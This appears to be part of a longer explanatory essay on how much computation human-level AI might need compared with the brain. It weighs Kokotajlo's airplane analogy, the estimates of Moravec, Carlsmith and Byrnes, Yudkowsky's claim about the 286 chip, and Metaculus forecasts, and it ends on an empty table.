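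The last step doesn't follow from the rest. A machine that works differently from a brain could need less computation, about as much, or far more, and the history of flight offers some support for each possibility. Two of the people who worked out the analogy in detail used it to argue that computing power matters a great deal.

### Enough power to fly a shingle

In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1976) compared AI researchers to inventors trying to build airplanes with weak engines. He was working on computer vision at Stanford, and he thought the field was struggling mainly because its computers were 100,000 to a million times too slow for things people do naturally, such as seeing. Birds, bats and insects had shown that flight was possible long before people managed it, but a flying machine is extremely hard to design without enough power for its weight.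 With enough power, he wrote, even a shingle will fly. Inventors can then learn aerodynamics by improving bad airplanes, which is quicker than deriving the best airplane from first principles.

He thought that AI researchers already knew brute-force solutions to most of their problems. Their computers couldn't run these solutions, so they spent years looking for methods that needed less computation but might not exist. On faster machines, they could run the inefficient programs, compare the results and improve the programs that worked best.

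To find out how much power was enough, Moravec compared human vision with the PDP-10, the standard computer in AI research at the time. He treated the signal from the optic nerve's million fibers as a picture with a million points. He took the visual cortex to be a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that applies one simple operation to the picture, such as sharpening it, and used the same ten pictures per second as in his estimate for the retina:

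1,000 operations per picture × 10 pictures per second = 10,000 operations per second

A PDP-10 needed at least 160 seconds for one such operation, which made it 1.6 million times too slow. A program could skip some operations on some parts of the picture, so he lowered his estimate to about 100,000 times too slow.

*Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) is an unpublished reply to an earlier paper by Moravec. The computer file is labeled with the initials JMC, presumably those of John McCarthy, who led Stanford's AI laboratory. The writer saw no guarantee that the AI ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, a thousand times more than Moravec considered necessary. He also thought that the computers of 1976 could reach human-level intelligence if someone programmed them well enough.

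That second claim is a very strong version of the view that a machine could need less computation than the brain. But it depends on a belief about programs that nobody had written, and the history of flight doesn't support that belief.

### Shorty and Longs

The fullest recent version of the analogy is *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), by Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts the development of AI. It compares two imaginary debates. One is about when "transformative AI", meaning AI powerful enough to change the world on a large scale, will arrive. The other takes place in the late 1800s and is about when people will build flying machines. In both, a character called Shorty expects the technology soon and a character called Longs doesn't.

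| Step in the debate | AI | Flying machines |
|---|---|---|
| Shorty's starting point | Brains are giant neural networks, so giant artificial networks could do what they do | Birds are winged creatures that paddle through the air, so winged machines could too |
| Longs on the differences | Brains seem to learn by another method, may depend on glia and on chemistry inside cells, and can reassign tissue after damage | Birds flap, may depend on air passing between their feathers and on tiny eddies, and can regrow lost parts |
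| Shorty's key variables | Size of the network and training time | Power and weight of the engine |
| Shorty's milestone | Enough computation to train a network as big as a brain for as long as a human lifetime | Engines with more power for their weight than bird muscle |
| Longs on unexplained abilities | Brains learn from less data, and nobody knows why | Birds soar without flapping and steer without crashing, and nobody knows how |
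| Longs on the search for a design | Evolution needed billions of generations, so designers may have to search in a similar way | Evolution needed billions of generations, so designers may have to search in a similar way |

Shorty admits that many details will remain after the milestone, but expects people to work them out within a few years. Longs thinks the details are so hard to work out that the milestone is useless for forecasting. A friend of Kokotajlo who had read a draft supplied the first list of differences between brains and artificial networks, and the list about birds imitates it point by point.

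Shorty's milestone for AI concerns the computation needed to create a system, not to run one. It resembles lifetime compute, which is an estimate of the brain's computing power multiplied by the roughly one billion seconds a person takes to grow up. An estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s gives 10^24 FLOP. Kokotajlo deliberately left "size" and "training time" vague, so he didn't commit to a figure.

Shorty turned out to be right about flight. Kokotajlo and his research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, collected the power-to-weight ratios of old engines (power per kilogram) and plotted them by year against the ratio for bird muscle. The engines improved over time, and the first airplanes flew at about the time when engines matched bird muscle. The motor of the Wright Flyer, which flew in 1903, had a ratio close to that of bird muscle. Kokotajlo had guessed this before he looked for any data. He checked the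 Wrights' motor halfway through his first draft and had the rest of the graph made while he wrote the second.

He had heard that the Wright brothers succeeded because they studied birds, tested their ideas in wind tunnels and learned from many trials. The graph persuaded him that insight and experiment determined who invented the airplane, but that the decade in which it was invented depended on engines.

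### Why a complicated brain proves little

Most of the essay is about evolution. Kokotajlo supposes that a fairly simple network ten times the size of his brain, trained for ten times as long, would be enough for transformative AI. He thinks human brains would look exactly as they do even if this were true, and gives several reasons.

Evolved creatures are generally hard to understand, even when a simple machine can do a similar job. Before the Wright brothers, people watched buzzards glide from horizon to horizon and couldn't explain how, because few realized that air moves up and down as well as sideways. Engineers built airplanes without a complete theory of flapping flight, and they still lack one more than a century later.

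A brain ten times as big would also use ten times the energy, make its owner less mobile and be very difficult to give birth to, so evolution would favor ways to get the same abilities from a smaller brain. An animal can't easily take ten times as long to learn, either, because a longer childhood gives predators more chances to eat it. It does better if some of the right behavior is instinctive.

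Evolution also needs almost no extra resources to refine the brain, since millions of individuals live and die over millions of generations whether or not their brains are improving. And some of the brain's complexity may have little to do with ability. An animal with a highly capable brain but no inborn drives might use its abilities for something other than having children, and natural selection would remove it. Perhaps most of the instincts and specialized parts exist to direct the brain toward goals that favor reproduction.

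The logic is easier to check in terms of probability. Suppose someone is unsure whether a simple design would work, and then learns that the human brain is complicated. The odds that a simple design would work should change as follows:

new odds = old odds × P(complicated brain if a simple design works) ÷ P(complicated brain if it doesn't)

If evolution nearly always produces complicated brains, the probability of a complicated brain is close to 1 under both hypotheses, so observing one hardly changes the odds. With probabilities of 0.95 and 1, for example, even odds would become 0.95 to 1. The brain's complexity doesn't support Shorty's side either, because it doesn't show that a simple design exists.

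### A test for objections

Kokotajlo rejects as bogus the common argument that transformative AI is far away because the brain has some seemingly important property that evolution took a long time to produce and that nobody knows how to give to a machine. Brains would have many such properties even if transformative AI were imminent, so listing them provides almost no evidence about timing.

He thinks a good objection must show that a property is probably necessary for transformative AI, and that it is so hard to obtain that people won't find it soon after they have large enough networks and enough time to train them. Flapping, soaring and taking off from rough ground matter to birds, but they fail the first condition because airplanes can do without them. Control in the air meets the first condition, since an airplane that nobody can steer is useless, but he thinks it failed the second.

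He applies the test to data efficiency, the ability to learn from few examples. People need far less data than AI systems did in 2021, and a person who learned as slowly as those systems would be severely disabled. By itself this is the bad kind of argument, because airplanes work fine even though a bird with an airplane's energy efficiency would probably die quickly.

A better version of the argument starts from the jobs that transformative AI would have to do, such as managing corporations, leading armies and designing new chips. A slow learner would make serious mistakes for years, and by the time it had enough experience, the world would have changed. Data efficiency therefore seems necessary. One could argue that it is also hard to achieve, since researchers have tried for decades without success. Bigger networks learn from less data, but even networks a few orders of magnitude larger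 than today's might still need far more data than people do. A computer could search for a better design, but evolution's search was so long that a modest search might fail.

Kokotajlo considers this a good argument but doesn't accept it. He made up the factual claims to show what a persuasive case would look like, and suspects that some are false. He also thinks that someone in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly that airplanes would have to wait until machines were as energy-efficient as birds. A commenter on the essay later pointed to EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari video games from about two hours of play, as a sign that the problem was easier than it looked. But a video game gives a clear score within minutes, whereas a manager may wait years to find out whether a decision was right.

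The test puts the burden of proof on Longs. Shorty also has to show that size and training time are the key variables for AI, since the milestone matters only if they are. Kokotajlo acknowledges that his essay doesn't argue that they are.

### How much computation the analogy suggests

Airplanes have no feathers and don't flap, which suggests that a machine can do what an animal does without copying many of the animal's details. If dendrites and glia are like feathers, a simple model of the neuron may be good enough. But airplanes do have wings, which produce lift in much the same way as a bird's. Someone who thinks that a complicated process in dendrites is essential can reply that it is like the wings. The analogy can't settle this, because people know which parts of a bird matter for flight only because they have studied aerodynamics, and they have no equally good theory of thinking.

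Leaving out a part also doesn't guarantee that the machine will need fewer resources. A propeller is simpler than a flapping wing, but it works only with a powerful engine. Similarly, simple artificial neurons might work only in enormous numbers.

The graph of engines suggests that computing power on the scale of the brain's is a real milestone. Kokotajlo thinks extra power makes the search for a working design easier, because more designs will work and some of them will be simple. Without the Wrights, he argues, somebody would have flown eventually, since improving engines kept making the problem easier. He doesn't claim that a machine needs this much computing power, or that it is enough by itself. A hundred times more power would not have made Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine work.

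The energy efficiency of airplanes points to a higher figure. According to Kokotajlo, who cites a comparison by AI Impacts, airplanes don't come anywhere near the energy efficiency of birds. One way to measure this is the energy needed to carry each kilogram one meter in level flight:

joules per kilogram per meter = 9.8 ÷ (lift-to-drag ratio × efficiency of the engine or muscle)

The lift-to-drag ratio is the upward force on the wings divided by the air resistance. A flyer with a ratio of 10 that turns 20 percent of its fuel into useful work needs 4.9 joules to carry each kilogram one meter. A soaring bird needs much less from its muscles because rising air does part of the work. Whether airplanes are less efficient than birds depends on which ones are compared. A modern airliner has long, slender wings, and its engines turn a larger share of their fuel into useful work than muscles do with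 food, so it can do better on this measure than a small bird that flaps all the way. The claim that airplanes are less efficient is safer for the Wright Flyer, or when the comparison is with birds that are good at soaring.

Early airplanes are the relevant comparison for forecasting the first human-level AI. They flew even though they wasted fuel, and if computation in AI corresponds to fuel, the first such system may need more computation than a brain uses. Kokotajlo's imaginary network fits this pattern. It is ten times the size of a brain, so running it would take about ten times as much computing power. Training it for ten times as long would take about 100 times lifetime compute, or 10^26 FLOP if the brain estimate is 10^15 FLOP/s.

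But fuel in the analogy doesn't have to correspond to computation. It could also stand for electricity, in which case the analogy suggests only that a machine may use more energy than a brain. Kokotajlo compares fuel to data in his own example.

Concluding that AI could need less computation than a brain requires another premise, such as that evolution left a lot of waste in the brain that a programmer could avoid. Such premises may be true, but the evidence for them comes from sources other than airplanes.

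Human-powered flight is the closest thing to an exception. By Kokotajlo's rough estimate, the muscles of a fit person at peak effort deliver about a tenth as much power for their weight as a bird's. In 1976 Moravec cited attempts at human-powered flight to show how hard it is to fly without enough power. A year later a cyclist pedaled the Gossamer Condor, a very light airplane designed by Paul MacCready, around a figure-eight course. With a good enough design, muscle about a tenth as powerful for its weight as a bird's was therefore sufficient for flight.

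This happened more than seventy years after the Wright Flyer, and MacCready had better materials and decades of aerodynamics to draw on. The Gossamer Condor was also slow and fragile and carried only its pilot. If AI followed the same course, the first human-level systems would use a lot of computation, and people would later learn to manage with less. This assumes that programs for thinking have as much room for improvement as airplanes did.

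### Whether engines set the date

Kokotajlo describes flight as weak evidence that transformative AI will arrive at Shorty's milestone. Flight is a single case, and he knew when airplanes had appeared before he chose which variable to compare with birds. He could have plotted many other quantities that inventors worked with. Power-to-weight ratio was a sensible choice, and he made it before seeing the engine data, which makes the evidence somewhat stronger. It would be much stronger if someone in 1890 had used the ratio to predict when airplanes would appear.

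The data are incomplete because Nanjajjar couldn't find the power or weight of many of the engines he had read about. Kokotajlo assumes that the sources would have mentioned any engine far ahead of its time. Most of the figures for steam engines use the weight of a whole locomotive. Kokotajlo guesses that the engine was half of that weight, which would make the true power-to-weight ratios about twice as high. This probably matters little for the date, because the two best steam engines on the graph needed no correction.

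The graph's bar for birds is based on the muscles of one species, but Kokotajlo says the graph would look much the same if the average bird's muscles were twice or half as powerful. Uncertainty about the brain matters more, because Carlsmith's plausible range for its computing power is wide enough to move the date of a milestone by about twenty years. The forecast would therefore be very imprecise even if AI repeated the history of flight exactly.

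A match between engines and bird muscle could also be partly a coincidence. An airplane has to lift a person, a frame and its fuel, and the power this takes depends on the wings and the speed, not on the power of a bird's muscles. Kokotajlo points out that the engines of the first airplanes may have been the first power source substantially better for flight than a person flapping or pedaling. If so, inventors passed the levels of both human and bird muscle within a fairly short period, and we can't tell from the data which level mattered, if either did.

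The Wrights spent years learning to balance and steer, and by 1902 they had a glider they could control well. They added an engine the following year. This counts against Kokotajlo's argument, made in a discussion with readers, that people solved the problem of control very quickly once engines were good enough, and not before.

In 1903, Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, tried to launch a full-size airplane whose engine had several times as much power for its weight as the Wrights' engine. The airplane fell into the Potomac River on both attempts, the second nine days before the Wrights flew, probably because of a problem with its frame or launching gear. His failure despite the better engine fits the view that insight and experiment decided who flew first. Both teams were ready to try in the same year, which also fits the claim that progress in engines determined the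 decade in which airplanes first flew.

One of Kokotajlo's examples shows how easy it is to underestimate the problem of control. He tried to describe a craft simple enough for anyone to fly with an engine 100 times more powerful than the Wrights had. It was a U-shaped machine with a rotor on each tip, a small propeller for steering and a low center of gravity. Readers told him that a low center of gravity doesn't make a helicopter stable, and he admitted the mistake. The craft would have had enough power, but someone would still have had to work out how to balance it.

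### Whether computation is like engine power

An engine pushes an airplane forward, and the wings turn that motion into lift by a process that engineers understand. A commenter objected that nobody has a comparable account of how arithmetic turns into thought. Power can make up for poor design in an airplane, but the commenter argued that this gives little reason to expect computation to do the same in AI. Kokotajlo replied that his case for AI didn't depend on flight. He thinks computation can replace insight in two ways. Bigger networks trained for longer perform better, so developers can compensate for a poor design by making the network larger. Developers can also use computers to search for better designs automatically.

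The first way is closer to what happened with engines. If it works for AI, it does so because of facts about neural networks that have nothing to do with airplanes.

The analogy leaves out the computation needed to search for designs. Developers with 1,000 times the computation needed to train one brain-sized network for a human lifetime can try 1,000 different networks and keep the best. If they have only enough for one, they have to use much smaller networks, or much shorter training, to try many designs. As the commenter pointed out, if a search uses up nine orders of magnitude of that computation, each network gets a billionth of it. The milestone is based on a network as big as a brain, so it is of little use for predicting when a search among much smaller networks will succeed.

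The commenter also distinguished between a resource that helps people do research and one that makes research less necessary. A good engine did both for flight, because it let inventors test their designs and learn from the results, and it also made poor designs good enough to fly. Faster computers clearly help AI researchers run more experiments. Shorty and Longs disagree about how far faster computers can also reduce the need for new ideas, as Moravec and his critic did in 1976.

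Flight is also easier to recognize than intelligence. Anyone who saw the Wright Flyer leave the ground and land under control could agree that it had flown. Human-level AI involves many tasks, and a system can be far better than people at some of them and useless at others. By an equally broad standard, airplanes still haven't matched birds, since no airliner can perch on a branch, feed itself or heal a damaged wing. People stopped caring about these abilities because they wanted airplanes to carry passengers and cargo. Kokotajlo relaxes the standard for AI in a similar way, noting that a very powerful research tool could transform the world without having every human ability. Such a tool might need less computation than a complete substitute for a person, but calling it "human-level" would be misleading.

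A different commenter thought the comparison makes intelligence look easier than it is. Flight evolved separately in birds, bats, insects and pterosaurs, which suggests that there are many ways to fly and that none is very hard to find, but only one species developed human-level intelligence. Moravec had drawn a more hopeful conclusion from evolution, that intelligence was easier to construct than people often assumed. He noted that octopuses and squid evolved large brains and camera-like eyes independently of vertebrates, and that crows and ravens solve difficult problems with parts of the brain that mammals don't have. These animals are evidence that evolution can produce learning and problem-solving more than once. They are weaker evidence about the abilities that AI forecasts usually cover, such as writing software or running a company, because none of these animals has them.

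### Other inventions with natural models

Kokotajlo wanted someone to examine more cases in which people tried to build what nature had already produced. He wrote that if flight turned out to be typical, that would be strong evidence that AI will arrive soon. His readers suggested several cases.

One was nuclear fusion, where the natural model is the sun. Temperature and pressure look like the key variables, and an optimist could have said that controlling the hot gas was a detail. Experiments have long since reached conditions comparable to the sun's, but fusion power plants don't exist. Another reader answered that the sun is a poor target because it releases very little energy for its size. Even perfectly controlled, an ounce of it would be no use in a power station, so a reactor has to reach more extreme conditions. If he is right, reactors still haven't reached the necessary values of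 the key variables, and fusion isn't a counterexample to Shorty's way of forecasting. But it shows that matching a natural model can be too low a target. Matching the brain might be too low a target as well, if people can't find a program as good as the one evolution found.

A harder case for Shorty is a tiny robot that copies itself and manufactures things, as living cells do. Engineers can make small, precise structures using chip-making methods and biotechnology. But the reader who raised this example doubted that precision would help much, because someone who could place every atom in a cubic millimeter of material would still have to know where to put them. Kokotajlo suspected that this wasn't a counterexample either, but said he didn't know enough about the technology to be sure. He thought AI had an advantage over such robots, because a computer can automatically test many designs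 for a program, while nobody has an equally convenient way to test designs for a molecular machine.

Cameras and solar panels also have natural counterparts in eyes and leaves. A solar panel turns a larger share of sunlight into usable energy than a leaf does, and by a completely different process. That makes it a better precedent than the Wright Flyer for a machine that needs less than its natural model. But a leaf also has to grow, repair itself and turn the energy into sugar, so the panel does only part of the leaf's job. Using such cases to forecast AI would require choosing them without regard to how they turned out, deciding what the key variable was in each, and checking whether the machine became useful at about the time it matched the organism on that variable.

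## Arguments that a machine could need less computation than the brain

Anyone arguing that AI could need less computation than the brain uses has to identify brain activity that a program could leave out or do with fewer operations. Carlsmith lists several candidates when he explains why even 10^13 FLOP/s, the bottom of his plausible range, might be more than the brain's abilities require.

### Noisy neurons and inherited parts

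A machine might need less computation than the brain because it could do without the brain's redundancy. Neurons are unreliable, and many of them may carry the same information so that their errors cancel out. If each of n neurons represents a quantity with an independent random error, averaging them divides the error by √n, so 100 neurons are ten times as accurate as one. A digital computer doesn't have this noise and can store the quantity as a single number. It could save even more on connections. If every neuron in one group of 100 sends signals to every neuron in another group of 100, 10,000 synapses link the groups, and a program might replace them all with one weight.

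Recordings from living brains give this idea some support. A local network of thousands of neurons could in principle vary in thousands of independent ways, but Wärnberg and Kumar suggested in 2017 that about ten variables describe its activity. Markus Meister, a neuroscientist who studies the retina, told Carlsmith that the brain probably uses huge numbers of neurons for one variable because a single neuron can't represent it reliably. Carlsmith wrote that with more time he would have investigated this possibility first. But laboratory animals usually perform very simple tasks, and harder tasks might bring out more variation. A short description of a network's activity also doesn't show how much computation produced it, just as a written chess move doesn't show how long the player thought about it.

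A program might also calculate the result of neurons' activity directly, without modeling the neurons. About 30 neurons in the stomachs of crabs and related animals produce rhythms that control muscles, and Carlsmith thinks a program could perhaps generate the rhythms this way. In locusts, a neuron that helps the insect avoid collisions seems to use the electrical behavior of its dendrites and cell body to add, multiply and take logarithms. A computer can do all of these with a few instructions, far fewer than a detailed model of the cell would take. But Eve Marder, an expert on the crab circuit, pointed out that the circuit's biological details help it switch smoothly between rhythms, which most computer models can't do. A shortcut may therefore lack abilities that a simple test wouldn't check.

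Several of the experts thought that neurons probably do something simple because they handle so little information. A neuron might receive 10,000 to 100,000 bits per second and send out about 10. Carlsmith suspects this is a good argument, but he doesn't know how to turn it into a number of FLOP/s. A small input can still require a lot of computation. Factoring RSA-240, a number of about 800 bits, took the equivalent of 900 years on one processor core.

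A machine might not need equivalents of some whole brain regions. The cerebellum has about 69 billion neurons, roughly 80 percent of the brain's total, yet some people born without one reportedly had only mildly affected intelligence, though others had severe impairments. In a study of 71 patients who had half of the brain removed or disconnected to stop severe seizures, IQ changed by less than 15 points in 34 of the 53 for whom the researchers reported a change. These patients were already ill before surgery, so the comparison is with a damaged brain.

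Carlsmith doubts that leaving out brain regions would reduce the computation needed by even a factor of ten. The cerebellum has most of the brain's neurons but only about a tenth of its mass, and most of its cells have few synapses, which matter more than neuron count in his estimate. Some human tasks, such as neurosurgery or calligraphy, probably depend on the cerebellum. A machine that only had to write software might need to reproduce less of the brain, but it would do less than a person can.

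Evolution also faced restrictions that engineers don't. A brain has to fit inside a skull, run on about 20 watts, and grow and maintain itself. The instructions for building it have to fit in a genome that holds at most about one gigabyte. Its parts are slow, and natural selection could only modify them, not redesign them from scratch. Moravec noted that even very simple bacteria release chemicals that affect other cells, much as neurons do, and thought that animals were stuck with this primitive way of signaling.

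Of these restrictions, slow parts and an inherited design are reasons to expect the brain to waste computation, but a tight energy supply is a reason to expect it to be efficient, because an animal would have needed more food to fuel useless activity. A simpler machine, as in Kokotajlo's argument about evolved designs, might also have to be much bigger than a brain and use more computation to work.

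### One gaming PC

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes uses such considerations to estimate how much computing power it would take to run an AI that could invent science and technology as well as the mathematician John von Neumann, three years after it becomes widely known how to build one. He starts with Carlsmith's count of spikes and lowers it.

Carlsmith allowed for 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. Byrnes thinks 10^14 is a much better guess, because the higher figure seems to come from an unexplained number in a talk and from a calculation that rounded several numbers up. That calculation also treated all neurons like the cortex's pyramidal cells, which have thousands of synapses each. Byrnes thinks the average synapse receives closer to 0.1 spikes per second than 1, and estimates that 10^13 to 10^14 spikes pass through the brain's synapses each second.

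Byrnes then allows 1 FLOP for each spike, where Carlsmith allowed up to 100. He was influenced by a model of pyramidal cells that needs only simple logic. In a simplified version, each dendrite has clusters of ten neighboring synapses and produces its own spike if all ten synapses in any one cluster receive signals at once. A program can check this without multiplying anything, so it could use well under 1 FLOP per spike. A commenter objected that synapses have adjustable strengths, which a program has to multiply and add up. Byrnes replied that neuroscientists have long disagreed about whether some synapses in the cortex have many possible strengths or only two.

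Finally, he takes off a factor of perhaps 100, because a program could run the brain's learning method directly instead of simulating the neurons that carry it out, just as a laptop can multiply without simulating a calculator. The arithmetic is:

10^13 to 10^14 spikes through synapses per second × 1 FLOP = 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s

10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s ÷ 100 = 10^11 to 10^12 FLOP/s

Byrnes gives 10^14 FLOP/s as a very conservative upper bound instead of using the second result as his estimate, which leaves the factor of 100 as a safety margin. The Nvidia RTX 4090, a graphics card for gaming PCs, performs about 8.3×10^13 FLOP/s. In January 2023 he gave a 75 percent chance that one PC with this card would be enough for human-level AI at human speed. He gave an 85 percent chance that a high-end gaming PC on sale in 2033 would be enough to run such an AI at a fifth of human speed or faster.

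Byrnes's estimate falls below Carlsmith's range only with the factor of 100, which he says he does not justify. His confidence in the gaming PC therefore comes mostly from a low estimate of what the brain does, and only partly from the idea that a machine could do the same work with less computation.

He doesn't think the brain is badly designed, either. When people suggest other ways to build intelligence, he usually thinks the brain already works that way or has a better method. Leaving out processing that a scientist doesn't need, such as smell, might halve the computation. He expects a larger reduction from the change of hardware. In his view, the whole cerebellum is a workaround for slow signals in nerve fibers, a problem that computer chips don't have.

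Other people expect larger savings because evolution barely selected for the work they most want from AI, such as programming and inventing. Christiano, for example, argued in 2018 that a brain much smaller than an insect's could play chess far better than people do, and that a brain as capable as a crow's but designed for science might beat human scientists. Byrnes checked the chess claim and found it plausible, because a superhuman chess network probably has fewer than 50 million adjustable numbers, while a honeybee has about a billion synapses.

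That comparison is about size, however. Chess networks of this type apply most of their numbers once for each of the board's 64 squares, so evaluating one position could take about 6×10^9 FLOP, and the program evaluates many positions before it moves. By Carlsmith's method for synapses, the bee's brain would need between 10^8 and 10^11 FLOP/s. The chess program may therefore use at least as much computation as the bee's brain. It would still need far less than a human brain, but chess has fixed rules and a clear winner. Christiano said that nobody knows how much better people use their brains for science than for chess.

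### How much a brain has to remember

A gaming PC also needs enough memory. At one byte per synapse, a brain's 100 trillion synapses would fill 100 terabytes, about 4,000 times the RTX 4090's 24 gigabytes. Byrnes argues that the synapses hold at most about 100 billion bits of information, or roughly 10 gigabytes, an average of a thousandth of a bit per synapse.

He gets this figure from GPT-3, which OpenAI trained to predict text. He guesses that GPT-3 would fit in 100 gigabytes with little loss, and that it holds 100 times as much knowledge of grammar, vocabulary, celebrity gossip and similar subjects as any person does. A person's knowledge of these subjects would then take about 1 gigabyte. If that knowledge occupies about a tenth of the cortex, the whole cortex stores about 10 gigabytes. As a check, someone who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would end up with about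 the same amount.

The brain may need so many synapses because each one both stores information and performs calculations. If 1,000 calculations use the same fact, the brain may have to store it at 1,000 synapses. The visual cortex has to learn to detect edges separately for each part of the visual field, whereas a program can store one edge detector and use it everywhere.

The RTX 4090 can read 1,000 gigabytes per second, so it could go through 10 gigabytes 100 times each second. Byrnes doubts that thinking requires even this much reading. People often fail to notice that a painting resembles an old drawing until a friend mentions the drawing, which suggests that most memories are inactive at any given moment.

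In June 2024 Byrnes added two corrections. A reader had reminded him of Kim Peek, who had supposedly memorized at least 9,000 books almost word for word. The text of that many books, well compressed, would take about 3 gigabytes, and Peek also knew phone books, which are harder to compress. Byrnes now felt much more comfortable with a limit of 100 gigabytes than with 10. He also realized that he had confused the useful information in a memory with the capacity needed to acquire it. A learner may have to keep track of a vast number of unlikely hypotheses in case one turns out to be right, though it could discard nearly all of them afterward.

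Byrnes left his 75 and 85 percent figures unchanged because he had already allowed for errors of this size. But his upper limit, 100 gigabytes, would not fit on the card. The PC would need five cards, or it would have to keep most of the information in slower memory and fetch it when needed. Fetching it this way might work if most memories are inactive at any moment, but the estimate would then depend on an assumption that it didn't need at 10 gigabytes.

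Cannell, who read a draft, raised a more basic objection, which Byrnes understood to be that compressing a memory increases the computation needed to use it. A commenter illustrated the same point with programs that draw three-dimensional scenes. A compact neural network may use all its stored numbers to calculate the color of one point, while a program with a much larger table can look the color up in a few steps. If the brain's many synapses are like the table, a program with a small memory would need more than 10^14 FLOP/s.

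Byrnes tested this by comparing the brain with GPT-3. If a tenth of a 10^14 FLOP/s brain works on language for 0.3 seconds, it performs 3×10^12 FLOP. He estimated that GPT-3 needs about 3×10^11 FLOP to process one piece of text and learn from it, so the compact program seemed to use less computation than the brain. The commenter put GPT-3's figure closer to 8×10^11 and thought the brain might perform only 10^13 FLOP/s, which would mean that GPT-3 uses somewhat more. Both calculations assume that 0.3 seconds of human thought accomplishes about as much as one step of GPT-3, which nobody has shown.

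### Human-level AI on a chip from 1982

Yudkowsky has made a much stronger claim. When the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked him how much better algorithms could get on existing hardware, he replied that a superintelligence could probably run a human-level mind at human speed on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982, though possibly with less fine control of movement. He also said he wouldn't be surprised if people eventually managed it on a home computer from 1995, but thought it might take them a hundred or a thousand years to get fairly close. Byrnes found no written justification for either claim.

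Vision alone would be a problem for a 286. Seeing in real time takes at least a few operations on every point of every picture. Even with Moravec's modest assumptions of a million points and ten pictures per second, one operation per point adds up to 10 million operations per second. Early 286s ran at about 6 to 12 million clock ticks per second and needed at least two ticks for most instructions, so they were too slow for this. That rules out a full replacement for a person with ordinary sight, but not a machine that reads and writes text, since blind people think perfectly well.

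Memory is a more general obstacle. A 286 can address only 16 megabytes, however intelligent its programmer is. By Byrnes's figures for Kim Peek, that would hold about fifty books. Byrnes suspects that a mind needs more readily available knowledge than this to do what people do, and that the chip is too slow to make up for the shortage by working things out again each time. A disk could hold more, but the machine would have to wait for data from it.

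The 1976 reply to Moravec, which John McCarthy probably wrote, made a similar claim about the computers of its time. Vision would have been an even greater problem for those computers. Nobody can rule out such claims completely. A commenter on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* argued that a home computer from 1995 could store the genome of a simple bacterium, about 1.3 million base pairs, and a rough model of every atom in its largest protein. Perhaps a program could use these to design new technology and build itself a better computer. But a program that starts on an old PC and ends up on a much larger computer doesn't show that the old PC could run a human-level system.

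### The design work that evolution did

A program can save computation only if somebody finds it, and evolution has had much longer to improve the brain than engineers have had to improve AI. It may have given the brain finely tuned mechanisms that let people learn quickly from little data. Byrnes describes this view by comparing the brain to a learning program that was itself trained on millions of lifetimes. If this view is right, engineers without those mechanisms would have to use more computation instead, and AI could remain much less efficient than the brain for a long time.

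The brain may also use physics to get some results that take a computer many operations. Two electrical currents that flow into the same wire add up without extra circuitry, while a digital computer needs many transistors to add two numbers. Neurons in the owl's hearing system can detect timing differences of less than ten microseconds, which a simulation with one-millisecond steps would miss. Carlsmith mentions both as reasons why his range could be too low, though the owl's cells may be a rare exception. Erik De Schutter, one of the neuroscientists he interviewed, thought that evolution works by adding complexity and that it does so for good reasons.

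Byrnes mostly rejects this view. He thinks human intelligence depends on some fine adjustments, such as how the brain's networks connect and how fast they learn, but that a small team could find suitable settings by trial and error. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he guessed that a new, more brain-like kind of AI might need no more than 30 person-years of research to go from seemingly irrelevant to far beyond human ability. He admits this is an unusual opinion. In AI 2027, a well-known scenario of AI development, researchers spend millions of person-years crossing the same gap.

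The size of the genome gives him some support. Its one gigabyte can't specify 10^14 connections individually, so most of the brain's wiring must come from general rules and from learning. But a short set of rules can still be very hard to discover, just as someone may never guess a twenty-character password even though it takes up almost no memory.

### Sparse brains and dense chips

Even if a low estimate of the brain's operations per second is right, a chip rated at the same number of FLOP/s may not be able to perform them fast enough. Graphics chips reach their rated speeds by multiplying large tables of numbers in which every entry is used. In the brain, most neurons are silent at any moment and each one connects to only a tiny fraction of the others, so a chip imitating it could run below its rated speed.

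If a network has 1,000 neurons that each connect to 100 others, and 10 neurons fire in a given millisecond, then 1,000 signals arrive at synapses. A program that processes only those signals needs about 1,000 additions. A chip that multiplies the full table of possible connections does a million multiplications, nearly all of them by zero. A program can skip the zeros, but it then has to fetch scattered numbers from memory, and the chip loses much of its speed.

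A commenter raised this objection against Byrnes's gaming PC. He accepted 10^14 spikes through synapses per second, but estimated that a dense version of the network would have at least 10^15 connections, most of them zeros, and would have to update them all 100 times a second. That comes to 10^17 FLOP/s, a thousand times Byrnes's figure. Another commenter, an engineer who works on AI chips, multiplied 68 billion neurons by 1,000 connections and 1,000 updates per second and got 6.8×10^16 operations per second. An H100 can do about a thirtieth of this at its rated 8-bit speed. The network's weights would take 68 terabytes, which would fill the memory of about 850 80-gigabyte H100s.

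Byrnes answered that a program doesn't have to contain a copy of every neuron. If the brain represents an idea by a random set of active cells, a program could give the idea a serial number instead. It could also treat a column of 100 closely connected neurons as one unit and calculate what the column does. This would avoid most of the zeros, but he concedes that nobody really knows what such a column does. Until someone finds out, the commenters' estimates are a better guide to how much computation it takes to copy the brain's circuits than to how much a program that replaces them would need.

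### Eventual programs and first systems

Most forecasters on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, expected a higher requirement than Byrnes did. When Byrnes wrote, the median forecast from 108 users was that human-level AI would need 3×10^17 FLOP/s five years after its first demonstration. By November 2025, the median was 1.6×10^17, from 126 forecasters, on what appears to be the same question, Metaculus' *What will the necessary computational power to replicate human mental capability* (2019). The middle half of the forecasts ran from 3.5×10^14 to 5.4×10^19, and forecasters gave a 7 percent chance that the requirement would be below 10^12.

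The median is not an estimate of the minimum. According to an abstract of Aguirre (2019), *How many FLOPS for human-level AGI?*, either a full brain emulation or an AI that passes a demanding conversation test would count as human-level AGI. An emulation might need far more computation than a better program. Byrnes also suspected that forecasters were assuming no important new algorithms, and he found only one commenter with a specific argument for such a high number. The question may stay open until 2075, so the forecasters have had no results to learn from.

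Much of the difference between the estimates in this debate comes from different assumptions about who writes the program and how long they have to write it. The speeds of the two old computers in the table are approximate.

| Estimate | Who finds the program | Computing speed |
|---|---|---|
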